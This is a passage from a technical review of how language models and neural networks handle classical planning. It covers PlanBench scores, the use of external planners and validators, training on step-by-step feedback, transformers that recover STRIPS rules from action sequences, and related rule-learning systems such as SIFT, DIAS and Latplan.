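The planner made a huge difference to GPT-5.4 and none to Gemini 3 Flash, which had almost nothing left to gain.

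GPT-5.4's scores without a planner are suspiciously low. It averaged 28% over the four sets in the study by La Malfa and colleagues, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. The older o1-preview solved 53% of the Mystery problems in 2024. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it answered with little reasoning.

The scoring is also less reliable than VAL because another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each answer with a reference plan in English. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's scores without the planner varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it makes small differences meaningless.

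The advantage of calling a planner grows with the size of the problem. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks, described in English. When asked for a plan directly, every model scored 20% or below by 30 blocks, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is newer than any model in the comparison with the three planners. When given the domain file and asked for the problem file in PDDL, Gemini 3 Flash wrote every problem file correctly, up to 100 blocks.

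These direct-planning scores are much lower than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The "Flash" models are smaller and cheaper, and they started from English instead of PDDL. The difference is a reason not to treat any one result as the limit of what language models can do.

To write the problem file, the model only has to list the objects, the initial state and the goal. It doesn't have to track state, because the planner works out what every action does. High scores show that the model can translate a description accurately, which is useful but is a different ability from tracking state. The planner also guarantees only that the plan is valid for the file it receives, so if the model gets the goal wrong, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem.

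An LLM-Modulo system instead has a language model propose a plan and a program such as VAL check it, and the model tries again until a plan passes. By September 2024, such systems had reached 82% on part of PlanBench's Blocksworld set and 70% on Logistics. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the method also improves o1's results and can let cheaper models match o1 for less money. Any plan the system returns is valid, but the final score no longer shows how often the model was right by itself.

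### Training a model to check its own steps

If poor state tracking causes many bad plans, teaching a model to track state should produce better ones. Verma, La and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* with GPT-4 and a small model, Llama-3-8B.

In the first stage, the models trained on correct and incorrect plans, each with an explanation of why its actions worked or failed. The incorrect plans included impossible actions, applied effects wrongly, changed facts that should have stayed the same, or failed to reach the goal.

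In the second stage, the model wrote its own plans as chains of states and actions. For the three blocks, it would write the starting state, then unstack(C,A), then the resulting state, and so on. VAL checked each step, and the model trained on the result. In one variant, the feedback was only whether each step was valid. In another, it also identified the mistake, for example that pick-up(A) is impossible at the start because clear(A) is false.

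Verma and colleagues then tested the models on 100 problems from each of three PlanBench domains, with no feedback during the test:

| Model | Domain | Before training (%) | First stage only (%) | Both stages, valid/invalid feedback (%) | Both stages, detailed feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |
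| Llama-3-8B | Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | Logistics | 6 | 27 | 69 | 78 |

A model with only 8 billion parameters went from failing most Blocksworld problems to solving nearly all of them, so its size had not been the obstacle. Detailed feedback beat valid/invalid feedback in every comparison. The advantage was largest in Mystery Blocksworld, at 15 points for both models. This makes sense if the models had lacked the skill of checking preconditions and effects, because a model has nothing else to rely on when the names are meaningless.

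It is less clear how far the skill carries over to new domains. Verma and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen, but they don't name the training domains when they describe the data. If those included ordinary Blocksworld, the gains there would be less impressive. Names also still mattered after training. The Llama model solved 94% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 64% of the disguised ones, although the rules are the same.

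## Whether a network trained on action sequences recovers the rules

GPT-5 and the other models in the planning tests were trained on text about blocks, ferries and delivery trucks, so even a valid plan leaves some doubt about how they found it. Training a small network from scratch removes that doubt, because the researcher controls all of its training data. The data can consist only of recorded actions, such as unstack(C,A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), with each action replaced by an arbitrary symbol. The network is given no states, no preconditions and not even the word "block", and is trained only to predict which actions can come next.

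The action pick-up(A) is possible only if nothing is on A and the hand is empty, and neither fact appears in the training sequences. A network that predicts correctly on new sequences must therefore track the state in some form, and it may have learned the preconditions and effects. In a STRIPS world, we can check whether it has, because the true rules are written down.

### Board games and taxi routes

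Researchers first tried this with board games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of legal Othello moves without ever showing it a board. They trained probes to predict from the network's hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that took a weighted sum of the hidden states failed, but more flexible ones succeeded. Núñez-Molina and colleagues recount that weighted sums later worked too, once the labels changed from "black" and "white" to the color of the player who had just moved and the color of the opponent. The network had encoded the board from the player's point of view.

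Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They gave a transformer the square a piece was leaving and asked where the piece could go, which the model could answer only if it had tracked which piece was there. Trained on enough games, it usually gave a legal square. With fewer games, it did better if some of the training moves also named the type of piece.

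A successful probe shows that a network's hidden states contain information about the board, but not that the network has a consistent set of rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for consistency directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained one transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City, and nearly all the turns it proposed were legal. But the street map reconstructed from its predictions contained streets that don't exist, and the network often failed to reach the destination after a forced detour.

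Vafa and colleagues also checked whether a network treats two sequences alike when both lead to the same state. In the three-block example, unstack(C,A), put-down(C) leads to the same state as unstack(C,A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), put-down(B). A network with a coherent model of the blocks should allow exactly the same next actions after both. They found that networks could score almost perfectly on next-step prediction and still do badly on this kind of test.

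### The last action that matters

Núñez-Molina and colleagues moved the question to STRIPS, in a paper they released in September 2025 and later revised with new experiments. Their starting point is that a network can judge an action without computing the whole state, since the latest action that adds or deletes an atom settles whether it is true. They call a sequence of actions valid if, for every action aᵢ in it and every precondition p of aᵢ, one of these holds:

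- no earlier action adds or deletes p
- the last earlier action that adds or deletes p adds it

The first condition exists because the data don't include the starting state. If nothing has affected p yet, it might have been true from the start, so the definition assumes that it was. This is equivalent to starting every sequence in a state where all 16 atoms are true, and it allows some sequences that would be impossible on a real table. For example, pick-up(A), put-down(A), unstack(A,B) counts as valid. The first action requires A to be on the table and the last requires A to be on B, but no action before the last one adds or deletes on(A,B). In the revised version, each sequence begins with "setup actions" that convey the starting state.

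### What kind of pattern valid plans form

One way to find out whether a transformer can represent this check at all is to treat each ground action as a letter and each valid plan as a word, so that a problem's valid plans form a language. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to measure what different planning formalisms can describe.

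All STRIPS languages are regular, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize them. For three blocks, the machine needs at most 23 states: the 22 physically possible ones and one for sequences containing an impossible action. STRIPS languages also cannot count repetitions of an action. Höller and colleagues prove that if an action is possible twice in a row, the second time changes nothing. After the first time, everything on its add list is already true, and everything it deletes is already false unless the action also adds it back.

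No STRIPS problem has "do a exactly twice" as its only plan, because if the state after two a's satisfies the goal, so does the state after one. For the same reason, no STRIPS problem can accept exactly the plans in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. In *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, Lauer, Zhang and colleagues give the practical example of a budget in which the number of spending actions must equal the number of earning actions before them. No STRIPS problem accepts exactly the plans that meet this budget.

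Núñez-Molina and colleagues build on a sharper result from Lin and Bercher (2022), in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, that the valid action sequences of a STRIPS domain form a star-free language. A star-free language is one we can build from single letters by joining words end to end, by "or" and by "not", without an operation for repeating something any number of times. (The operation is written with a star, hence the name.)

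Some repeating patterns are star-free. Suppose the world has only block A, which starts on the table, and the goal is an empty hand. The valid plans are pick-up(A), put-down(A), repeated any number of times. If a stands for pick-up(A) and b for put-down(A), these are the words that don't begin with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. That description uses only "not" and "or". Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) give "an even number of a's and nothing else" as a regular language that is not star-free in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*.

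We can see why STRIPS falls on the easy side by writing out what makes a sequence invalid under the definition above. A sequence is invalid exactly when, for some atom p, there are positions j < i such that:

```
aᵢ requires p,
aⱼ deletes p, and
no action strictly between j and i adds or deletes p
```

This statement refers only to which action is at each position and the order of the positions. As Yang and colleagues note, such first-order statements define exactly the star-free languages. If the starting state is known, we can treat it as an action at the front that adds the true atoms and deletes the false ones, and the same argument applies.

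Yang and colleagues proved that transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages when each position in a sequence attends to, or collects information from, exactly one other position, and only on one side. The valid action sequences of any STRIPS domain form a star-free language, so some transformer of this kind can separate them from the invalid ones at any length.

The guarantee may not carry over to real transformers, which spread their attention over many positions, although they often concentrate it on very few. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. And it depends on STRIPS being unable to count. Plain STRIPS cannot describe a lamp with a single button that toggles it on and off. Predicting whether such a lamp is lit means deciding whether the number of presses is odd or even, and Yang and colleagues report that transformers fail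 to learn this in practice. So a network that does well on STRIPS worlds could still fail on that lamp.

### One attention head per atom

Núñez-Molina and colleagues turned the definition of a valid sequence into a network they call the STRIPS Transformer. It has one attention head, a separate unit that does its own attending, for each atom. For atom p, the network stores three numbers between 0 and 1 for every action:

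- Q: does the action require p?
- K: does the action add or delete p?
- V: does the action delete p?

With the right rules, every number is exactly 0 or 1. An atom on both the add list and the delete list would get V = 1, because the paper's update rule applies deletions last. The three-block example has 16 atoms and 18 actions, so the network has 16 × 18 × 3 = 864 numbers to learn.

The head for p computes the following for the action at position i:

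```
score:    S(i,j) = Q(i) × K(j)     for j < i
weight:   W(i,j) = S(i,j) × (1 − S(i,j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i,i−1))
output:   y(i)   = sum over j of W(i,j) × V(j)
```

The score is 1 if action i requires p and the earlier action j affects p. The weight is nonzero only for the latest such action, because a score of 1 for any later action makes one of the factors 0. The output is 1 if that latest action deleted p, making action i impossible.

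The table follows the head for clear(C) through the sequence unstack(C,A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(C), in which the last action is impossible:

| Position | Action | Q | K | V | Earlier action that gets the weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(C,A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | put-down(C) | 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
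| 4 | stack(B,C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | put-down(C) | 0 |
| 5 | pick-up(C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | stack(B,C) | 1 |

At position 4, two earlier actions have affected clear(C). The later one, put-down(C), added it, so stack(B,C) is valid. At position 5, pick-up(C) also requires clear(C), but the latest action to affect it is now stack(B,C), which deleted it. The heads for the other two preconditions of pick-up(C), ontable(C) and handempty, both output 0.

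The network then combines the heads with a smooth version of "or", 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…, which is 1 if any head outputs 1. A second "or" over the positions indicates whether any action in the sequence was impossible.

During training the scores are fractions, and the weight formula still works. Suppose the latest relevant action has a score of 0.9 and the one before it 0.8. The latest gets a weight of 0.9, and the one before gets 0.8 of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.08. The method is called stick-breaking attention because each action, going back in time, breaks a piece off whatever is left of a stick of length 1.

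After training, Núñez-Molina and colleagues round each number to 0 or 1 and read the rules from the network. An action's preconditions are the atoms with Q = 1, its delete list is the atoms with K = 1 and V = 1, and its add list is the atoms with K = 1 and V = 0. They prove that if the rounded network classifies every possible sequence correctly, these rules allow exactly the same sequences as the hidden ones. The heads are unlabeled, so a person still has to work out which atom, such as clear(C), each head stands for.

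### Learning the three-block world

The first version of the paper includes the three-block domain. The training sequences had up to 30 actions. A fifth of the sequences were valid, and each of the others ended in a single impossible action. The network trained on both kinds, with labels. The test had 10,000 sequences of up to 50 actions, half of them valid, from starting states that were not in training. A sequence counted as correct only if the network judged every action in it correctly. These are averages over ten runs with different random starting weights:

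| Training sequences | Test sequences correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 84.5 |
| 200 | 93.1 |
| 500 | 98.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 |
| 2,000 | 99.8 |

In every row, the network classified all of its training sequences correctly. With only 50 sequences, many sets of rules fit the data, and the network usually learned a wrong one. With 2,000, the run that did best in training scored 100% on the test.

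Núñez-Molina and colleagues helped the network by giving it the correct number of atoms. It also got labeled impossible actions, which a language model normally lacks, since ordinary next-word prediction trains on text that people wrote and includes no list of words that can't come next.

Even a network built for STRIPS doesn't always find the rules. In a toy domain with three atoms and three actions, nine of ten runs on 200 sequences recovered the hidden rules exactly. The tenth learned extra preconditions and effects, and its rules misclassified 20% of its training sequences. Weights that encode the correct rules existed, but training got stuck before reaching them.

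### Longer sequences and a more ordinary network

The revised version is more ambitious, with five domains (Blocksworld, Ferry, sliding-tile puzzles, mazes and Logistics) and sequences of up to 50 actions in training and 200 in testing (more for the large maze). It also adds a second network, a transformer that is ordinary except for its stick-breaking attention and has no numbers or heads set aside for particular atoms.

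Both networks trained on 100,000 sequences per domain, and researchers then extracted STRIPS rules from each network and gave the rules to a standard planner. The table gives results for the larger version of each domain, in the setup where every sequence begins with a list of the atoms in its starting state. "Sequences" is the share of test sequences judged correctly from beginning to end, and "plans" is the share of planning problems solved with the extracted rules. All figures are averages of three runs.

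| Domain | STRIPS Transformer, sequences (%) | STRIPS Transformer, plans (%) | Stick-breaking transformer, sequences (%) | Stick-breaking transformer, plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 28.6 | 53 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Ferry, 8 cars | 53.8 | 28 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Sliding tiles, 8 tiles | 65.0 | 63 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Maze, 7 × 7 | 2.1 | 0 | 95.8 | 98 |
| Logistics, 5 cities | 90.2 | 88 | 98.7 | 100 |

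The network with the rules' structure built in did much worse than the one without it. Its design guarantees that some set of weights classifies every sequence correctly, so the problem was in training. In eight-block Blocksworld, it classified an average of 54% of its own training sequences correctly over three runs, although the best run reached 98%. When each of 100 starting states had its own symbol, it classified 99.6% of test sequences correctly. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training sets make training less likely to get stuck.

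The stick-breaking transformer also needed less data. In Blocksworld, 1,000 training sequences were enough for its extracted rules to solve every planning problem. It scored above 90% on test sequences with 5,000 training sequences and 99.9% with 100,000.

They also trained transformers with ordinary attention, using two standard ways of encoding each action's position in the sequence. In Blocksworld, these classified only 23.7% and 36.3% of the long test sequences correctly, compared with 99.8% with stick-breaking attention.

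A likely reason is that ordinary attention gives equal weight to actions that match equally well, however old they are, unless the position encoding breaks the tie. In a sequence of 200 actions, the hand may have picked up block C and put it down dozens of times, and only the last of those actions determines whether C is clear now. The network has to learn to prefer later positions, and that preference has to hold far beyond the 50 actions it trained on. Stick-breaking attention has this preference built in for sequences of any length.

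The network could score 23.7% and still judge most actions correctly. In a sequence of 200 actions, that score corresponds to judging about 99.3% of actions correctly, if the mistakes are spread out at random. They probably were not, since the later positions were missing from training.

The rules extracted on short sequences from each of these three transformers also solved every Blocksworld planning problem. So the two networks that failed on long sequences had learned what each action requires and changes, but couldn't reliably track those changes over many steps.

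The result depends partly on the form of the extracted rules. Writing them as preconditions, add lists and delete lists brings in the STRIPS update rule, which leaves every unlisted atom unchanged however many actions follow. The planner applied this rule exactly and the two networks did not, so a good plan made from extracted rules is weak evidence that the network itself would track the same plan correctly.

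### How much the added actions reveal

The rules and the plans both depend on two types of extra action that Núñez-Molina and colleagues added to the sequences. Setup actions at the beginning give the starting state, either as one symbol for the whole state or as one action for each true atom. Test actions at the end each reveal a single fact. For example, a test for clear(A) is possible exactly when clear(A) is true, and it does not change the state.

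The test actions let us state goals. The goal "A on B and B on C" means a state in which the tests for on(A,B) and on(B,C) are both possible. Without the test actions, the network's internal representation might distinguish every state perfectly, but nothing would connect it to the atom on(A,B).

These tests can also be used to extract rules from a network that has no separate head for each atom. After any short action sequence, the tests that the network allows identify a state. The difference between the states before and after unstack(C,A) gives the action's add and delete lists. The atoms that are true in every state where the network allows the action are candidates for its preconditions.

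If there are few examples, an atom that happened to be true each time can look like a precondition, which makes the rules too strict. This may explain why, in the large maze with 50 different starting states in the data, the rules extracted from the stick-breaking transformer solved only 64% of the planning problems, even though the model judged essentially every test sequence correctly. The planner found no plan for the rest. With 100 starting states, the rules solved 99%.

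The auxiliary actions also give the network a vocabulary of 81 atoms for eight blocks, and each labeled test provides the true value of one atom at the end of a sequence. Suppose the test for clear(A) is impossible after some sequence but possible after the same sequence followed by unstack(C,A). Together, those two examples show that unstack(C,A) adds clear(A). With enough such pairs, a program could recover all the effects by simple comparison. The network therefore learns from actions alone only in a loose sense, because some of the actions provide direct information about the state.

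Fortunately, they also trained networks without the test actions. These are the average scores of the stick-breaking transformer on eight-block test sequences:

| How the sequence conveys the starting state | Without test actions (%) | With test actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence has the same starting state | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| One symbol for each of 100 starting states | 87.1 | 98.5 |
| A list of the atoms that are true | 95.1 | 99.8 |

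The first number in the first row is the cleanest test of the original idea. Apart from one fixed starting state, the network saw only action symbols and labels for whether each action was possible, yet it judged 96% of the long sequences correctly. To do this, it must have tracked something equivalent to the state. It didn't need the test actions for that, but they helped a lot when there were many starting states. Without them, the network seems to have memorized too much of its training data in those cases. Naming the type of piece during training helped the chess transformer in a similar way.

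Núñez-Molina and colleagues call this effect "symbolic alignment". To predict the tests, a network has to track each atom separately, which may push it towards an internal representation made up of the same parts as the true state. The scores alone can't confirm this hypothesis about the network's hidden states.

### Programs that work out the rules by logic

Planning researchers learned rules from action sequences long before they tried transformers. LOCM, a system by Cresswell, McCluskey and West, takes a set of valid sequences and produces a full domain file. It builds a small diagram of the stages each kind of object passes through. But it relies on rules of thumb, and Jansen and colleagues say that its properties and scope are not clear, so nobody can predict which domains it will get right.

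SIFT, a later algorithm from Geffner's group, does come with a guarantee. According to Gösgens and colleagues, it constructs the predicates itself, starting from the ways an action can affect an object. Blocksworld has six: pick-up(x) and put-down(x) can affect x, and stack(x,y) and unstack(x,y) can affect x or y. Each possible predicate about a single block is a non-empty subset of these six, which gives 63 candidates, and SIFT tests each one against the recorded sequences.

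The test assumes that actions are well-formed, never adding a true atom or deleting a false one. Each selected way of affecting an atom must either always add it or always delete it, and additions and deletions of the same atom must alternate. For example, the valid sequence pick-up(B), put-down(B), pick-up(B) rules out a predicate affected only by pick-up(x), because pick-up would have to add or delete the same atom twice in a row.

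Adding put-down(x) to the selection removes the contradiction, because in any valid sequence a block picked up from the table must be put down before it can be picked up from the table again. This selection is the predicate ontable, although SIFT isn't given that name. Selecting all six ways gives clear, which also alternates properly. In the six-step plan, clear(C) goes from false after unstack(C,A) to true after put-down(C) and back to false after stack(B,C).

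A few other selections survive. For example, stack and unstack, each affecting its first block, give a predicate that means "x is on another block". The Blocksworld file has no such predicate, but the predicate describes a real property of the blocks, so including it doesn't change which sequences are valid.

Checking whether the signs can be made to alternate is fast because each constraint involves only two yes-or-no choices, and the total time grows linearly with the amount of data. The preconditions can then also be derived from the sequences. Gösgens and colleagues report that, given a rich enough set of sequences, the learned domain is equivalent to the hidden one.

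SIFT needs only valid sequences, with no labeled failures or auxiliary actions, but it also needs the full list of arguments for each action, which reveals part of what it is meant to learn. Gösgens and colleagues have since relaxed this requirement. In their delivery domain, an extended version called SIFT+ can learn from the shorter record, which has only move(c'), pick(o) and drop(). It first invents a predicate that is true of exactly one cell at a time, the agent's position, and then uses it to fill in the missing cells.

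The transformers in the paper by Núñez-Molina and colleagues receive each action as a single symbol, without separate arguments. Since pick-up(A) and pick-up(B) are then unrelated symbols, the transformers have to learn the same rule separately for every block, and rules learned with eight blocks don't cover a ninth. SIFT learns schemas, which hold for any number of blocks.

SIFT depends on action schemas. With eight blocks, Blocksworld has 128 ground actions, and if each were a separate symbol without arguments, SIFT would have to consider 2^128 selections, or about 3 × 10^38. The transformer learned from data in which actions were represented this way. Núñez-Molina and colleagues hope that networks will also handle images and faulty records. A single wrong entry in a record can make SIFT reject a correct predicate. They also plan to extend their method to schemas.

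## What changes when the assumptions are dropped: noise, missing facts, indirect effects and chance

A STRIPS world leaves out much of what makes real ones difficult. In a real room, sensors make errors, some facts can't be observed, actions have side effects that nobody wrote down, and other people move things. A model that tracks blocks perfectly might still fail in a kitchen, so its score on blocks is weak evidence of how well it would do there.

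Low scores are more useful, because when a prompt states every fact and rule and the model still gets the next state wrong, we can't blame a vague question or a debatable answer. A robot in a kitchen also has to keep track of what it is holding, and a messier setting won't fix a model's failure to do this with three blocks. But familiar settings offer clues that bare rules don't. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer planning problems once random strings replaced the meaningful names. A model could therefore do badly on blocks with disguised names and better in a kitchen.

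Researchers have dropped some of the STRIPS assumptions separately, which lets us check both arguments against results.

### Noisy and incomplete records

Errors in a record make the rules harder to learn, but they don't change the world the record describes. If a camera misreads a block, the same four schemas still apply, so a tester can let a system learn from bad records and then score its rules in a noise-free world.

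Mourão, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2012), in *Learning STRIPS Operators from Noisy and Incomplete Observations*, generated sequences of 20,000 random actions in five planning domains. Half of the attempted actions were impossible and changed nothing. After each action, the learner received only 10%, 25% or 50% of the facts, and in the noisy versions each fact had a 1% or 5% chance of being reversed. In the three-block example, such a record of the starting state might contain ontable(B), clear(C) and, incorrectly, holding(A). The closed-world assumption can't apply to these records, so the learner treated a missing atom as unknown.

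For each action and each atom that could involve the action's arguments, the method first trains a simple classifier to predict whether the atom would change. It then turns the classifiers into rules. Starting from a situation in which the classifier predicts a change, it drops one condition at a time, the least influential first, and stops before the rule would cover a recorded case in which nothing changed. Finally, it merges the rules for single atoms into one schema.

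Noise adds unnecessary conditions to the intermediate rules. With 5% noise and a quarter of the facts visible, one rule for stack(x,y) implied that clear(y) changes when y is clear and on the table. But y doesn't have to be on the table, because the hand can also stack a block on top of a tower. The merging step removes many such conditions.

With complete and correct records, the method found the right schemas from fewer than 2,000 examples in every domain except Rovers. With noise and gaps, its error rate fell below 0.1 after about 5,000 examples. The error rate is the number of wrong or missing atoms divided by the number of places where an atom could appear. For stack(x,y), each of nine possible atoms could be a precondition or an effect, so a rate of 0.1 means about two mistakes in 18 places. The rules still predicted most changes correctly, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee valid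 plans, since a single missing deletion can let the hand put a block on itself.

Reiter and colleagues also removed the arguments. Their system, DIAS, receives only the action's name and the full states before and after it. A training example might consist of the starting state, the word "unstack" and the state in which the hand holds C. One part of the network uses the changes between the states to pick up to five objects that seem to be involved. Another part learns how likely each atom over those objects is to be a precondition, an addition or a deletion. Both parts train together on the error in the predicted next state.

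The researchers tested DIAS on 14 domains, with ten runs each. In each run, DIAS learned rules from a random walk in one small instance, and the researchers compared them with the true rules on larger instances. With clean records, 110 of the 140 runs produced rules that behaved exactly like the originals. Some of the failures came from the data. In Sokoban, a random walk soon pushes a box into a corner and yields little new information afterwards, and only two of ten runs succeeded. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes back, all ten succeeded.

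In a further set of 70 runs, the complete system got 56 exactly right, but only 12 without the part of its training that favors strict preconditions. The records contain only actions that worked, so they can't be used to prove that a precondition is necessary, and a learner without a preference for strict rules allows impossible actions.

Then they flipped randomly chosen atoms in the training states. The first row of the table comes from the 70 runs just described, and the others from five runs in each of the 14 domains:

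| Flipped atoms per transition, on average | Runs with exactly right rules (of 70) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 |

Flipping one atom per transition halved the successes. With this noise, no run recovered a version of Blocksworld with three action schemas, even with more training data. Four flips per transition are a severe test, because the false changes then equal or outnumber the real ones.

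In Logistics, the learned rules often allowed impossible actions, probably because the network dropped a true precondition when noise contradicted it in a few percent of the examples. In Visitall, the rules never allowed an impossible action in runs with up to four flips, but they ruled out some possible ones.

These results look much worse than those from 2012, but Mourão and colleagues accepted approximate rules, whereas the table counts only exact ones. Their learner was also given each action's arguments, so it had to track only four atoms to learn pick-up(B). At 5% noise, the chance of an error in at least one of those atoms is about 19% per state. DIAS has to search all the objects for the ones involved, so an error anywhere can make it select the wrong block.

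Records can also omit a predicate from every state. Jansen and colleagues removed `clear` and `ontable` from their Blocksworld records this way, and their algorithm still learned a correct domain because the remaining atoms determine both.

Gösgens and colleagues went further with SIFT+, which is given no states and, on average, only 55% of the action arguments. The rules it learned correctly classified every test sequence in all the domains they tried. In Blocksworld, the records contained only stack(y), unstack(x), pick-up(x) and put-down(). The algorithm first finds a property that a block gains when the hand picks it up or unstacks it, and that exactly one block loses at the next stack or put-down. This property is "holding", and the algorithm uses it to infer which block each stack action moved. It can then find the relation "on" and use it to identify the block underneath in every unstack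 action.

The method works only if the gaps can be filled in some order, with no circular dependencies. The guarantee also assumes, like SIFT's, that actions are well-formed, and that the initial state can be reached from every other state. The method can be slow. For Driverlog, a domain with drivers, trucks and packages, the program tested about 1.5 million candidate relations and took 31 hours.

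Gösgens and colleagues point out that their setting differs from random gaps and noise, because any predicate missing from their records is missing throughout. Exact recovery therefore carries over to records that are incomplete in a regular way, but it hasn't carried over to records with mistakes.

### States that nobody defined

In all of these experiments, people had defined the objects and actions in advance, such as blocks and stacking. Latplan, the system described in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021), is not given these definitions. It receives only pairs of unlabeled pictures, with each pair showing a scene before and after an action. The scenes come from the 8-puzzle and 15-puzzle, Blocksworld, Sokoban and two versions of LightsOut, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbors on or off.

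One network learns to compress each picture into a row of bits and to redraw the picture from them. A second network sorts the changes between rows into a limited number of actions. The system then writes a PDDL file in which the bits are the atoms, named, for example, z0 to z199. Given pictures of the start and the goal, an ordinary planner uses this file to search for a plan, and the first network turns each state of the plan back into a picture. In one example, the system found a 14-step plan for a 15-puzzle, the shortest possible.

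Nobody knows in advance what z36 stands for, so we can't check whether the system represents C as clear. The researchers instead decode the plan into pictures and run a program that checks whether the moves in them are legal, so they score whole pictures rather than single facts.

The hardest part was getting the learned actions into the form of add and delete lists. In an early version of Latplan, the network that predicted the next state received the current state and an action label, so it could learn an action that flips bit 12 from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. No STRIPS action can do this, just as none can describe the lamp with a single button, because an action's lists fix the result for every atom it changes. In LightsOut, pressing a light in the middle of the board flips five lights, and covering every combination of on and off takes 2^5 = 32 separate STRIPS actions for that one light.

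In *Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Action Model from Images*, Asai (2019) tried to keep the flips and write them out. For every action and every bit, Asai trained a set of decision trees to predict whether the bit would be 1 afterwards, and a program translated the trees into a logical condition. The resulting PDDL file was about as accurate as the neural network, but too large for the planner Fast Downward to solve the problems in reasonable time and memory. When Asai simplified the conditions, the goals became unreachable.

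The 2021 version avoids flips by design. Its network adds a number to each bit of the state and rounds the result, and the number depends only on the action. A large positive number turns the bit on whatever it was before, a large negative one turns it off, and a number near zero leaves it alone. No single number can turn the bit on when it is off and off when it is on. The learned actions therefore always translate into STRIPS effects, and if the world contains flips, the network has to represent them as several actions.

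Latplan has no action schemas, so it needs retraining whenever someone adds an object. It also needs a complete picture of the goal, so a partial goal such as "A on B and B on C" isn't enough.

### Effects that nobody listed

Take the version of Blocksworld in which the writer defines clear once instead of listing its changes:

```
clear(x)  ↔  no block is on x, and the hand is not holding x
```

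Six of the 18 effects in the four schemas then disappear. What's left for unstack(C,A) is that on(C,A) and handempty become false and holding(C) becomes true. The changes to clear(A) and clear(C) are now ramifications, and a program has to compute them in a second stage:

| Stage | on(C,A) | holding(C) | handempty | clear(A) | clear(B) | clear(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | true | false | true | false | true | true |
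| After the add and delete lists | false | true | false | false | true | true |
| After applying the definition | false | true | false | true | true | false |

Plain persistence produces the middle row, which is wrong about A and C in the same way as the misprinted Blocksworld file. So persistence has to apply only to the 13 basic atoms, not to the three that the definition determines.

The definition works because it derives clear from on and holding, not the reverse. The constraint that A is clear exactly when nothing is on it has no such direction. After the hand lifts C off A, the constraint would also hold if B had jumped onto A and A were still not clear. The ramification problem is deciding which facts should change without listing every consequence of an action.

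A STRIPS schema can list an action's indirect effects on `clear`, because an action changes `clear` for at most two blocks. Other indirect effects vary in number. Suppose `above(x,z)` means that x is somewhere above z in the same tower. Lifting the top block off a tower of three ends two of these relations, and lifting it off a tower of 500 ends 499. To list these effects, a schema would need a parameter for each block in the tower.

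In the late 1980s, Edwin Pednault designed the Action Description Language (ADL), which allows such effects. An ADL action can have conditional effects, which happen only if a certain fact holds before the action, and effects that apply to every object of some kind. PDDL adopted both. Carrying a briefcase moves everything inside it:

```
(:action carry
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (briefcase-at ?from)
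  :effect (and (briefcase-at ?to) (not (briefcase-at ?from))
               (forall (?x)
                 (when (inside ?x)
                   (and (at ?x ?to) (not (at ?x ?from)))))))
```

A briefcase that can hold any of ten objects has 1,024 possible sets of contents, and a direct translation into STRIPS would need a separate action for each. Answers to the ADL version can be checked the same way as in STRIPS, because a program can still compute the one correct next state.

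To represent such effects, Reiter and colleagues replaced the effect lists in DIAS with a small neural network that predicts each change from the current state. This version recovered 82 of 140 runs exactly, compared with 110 for the original. All 14 test domains were ordinary STRIPS domains, which don't need the extra flexibility. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy drops when the flexibility is unnecessary, but not how well the network would learn the briefcase domain.

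Lists of preconditions are also incomplete outside the test. In the Blocksworld file, three facts are enough to make pick-up(B) possible. On a real table, B might be glued down or too hot to touch, or the robot's battery might be flat, and no list of such obstacles is ever complete. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A STRIPS file avoids it by defining the listed preconditions as sufficient.

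### Hidden consequences in a kitchen

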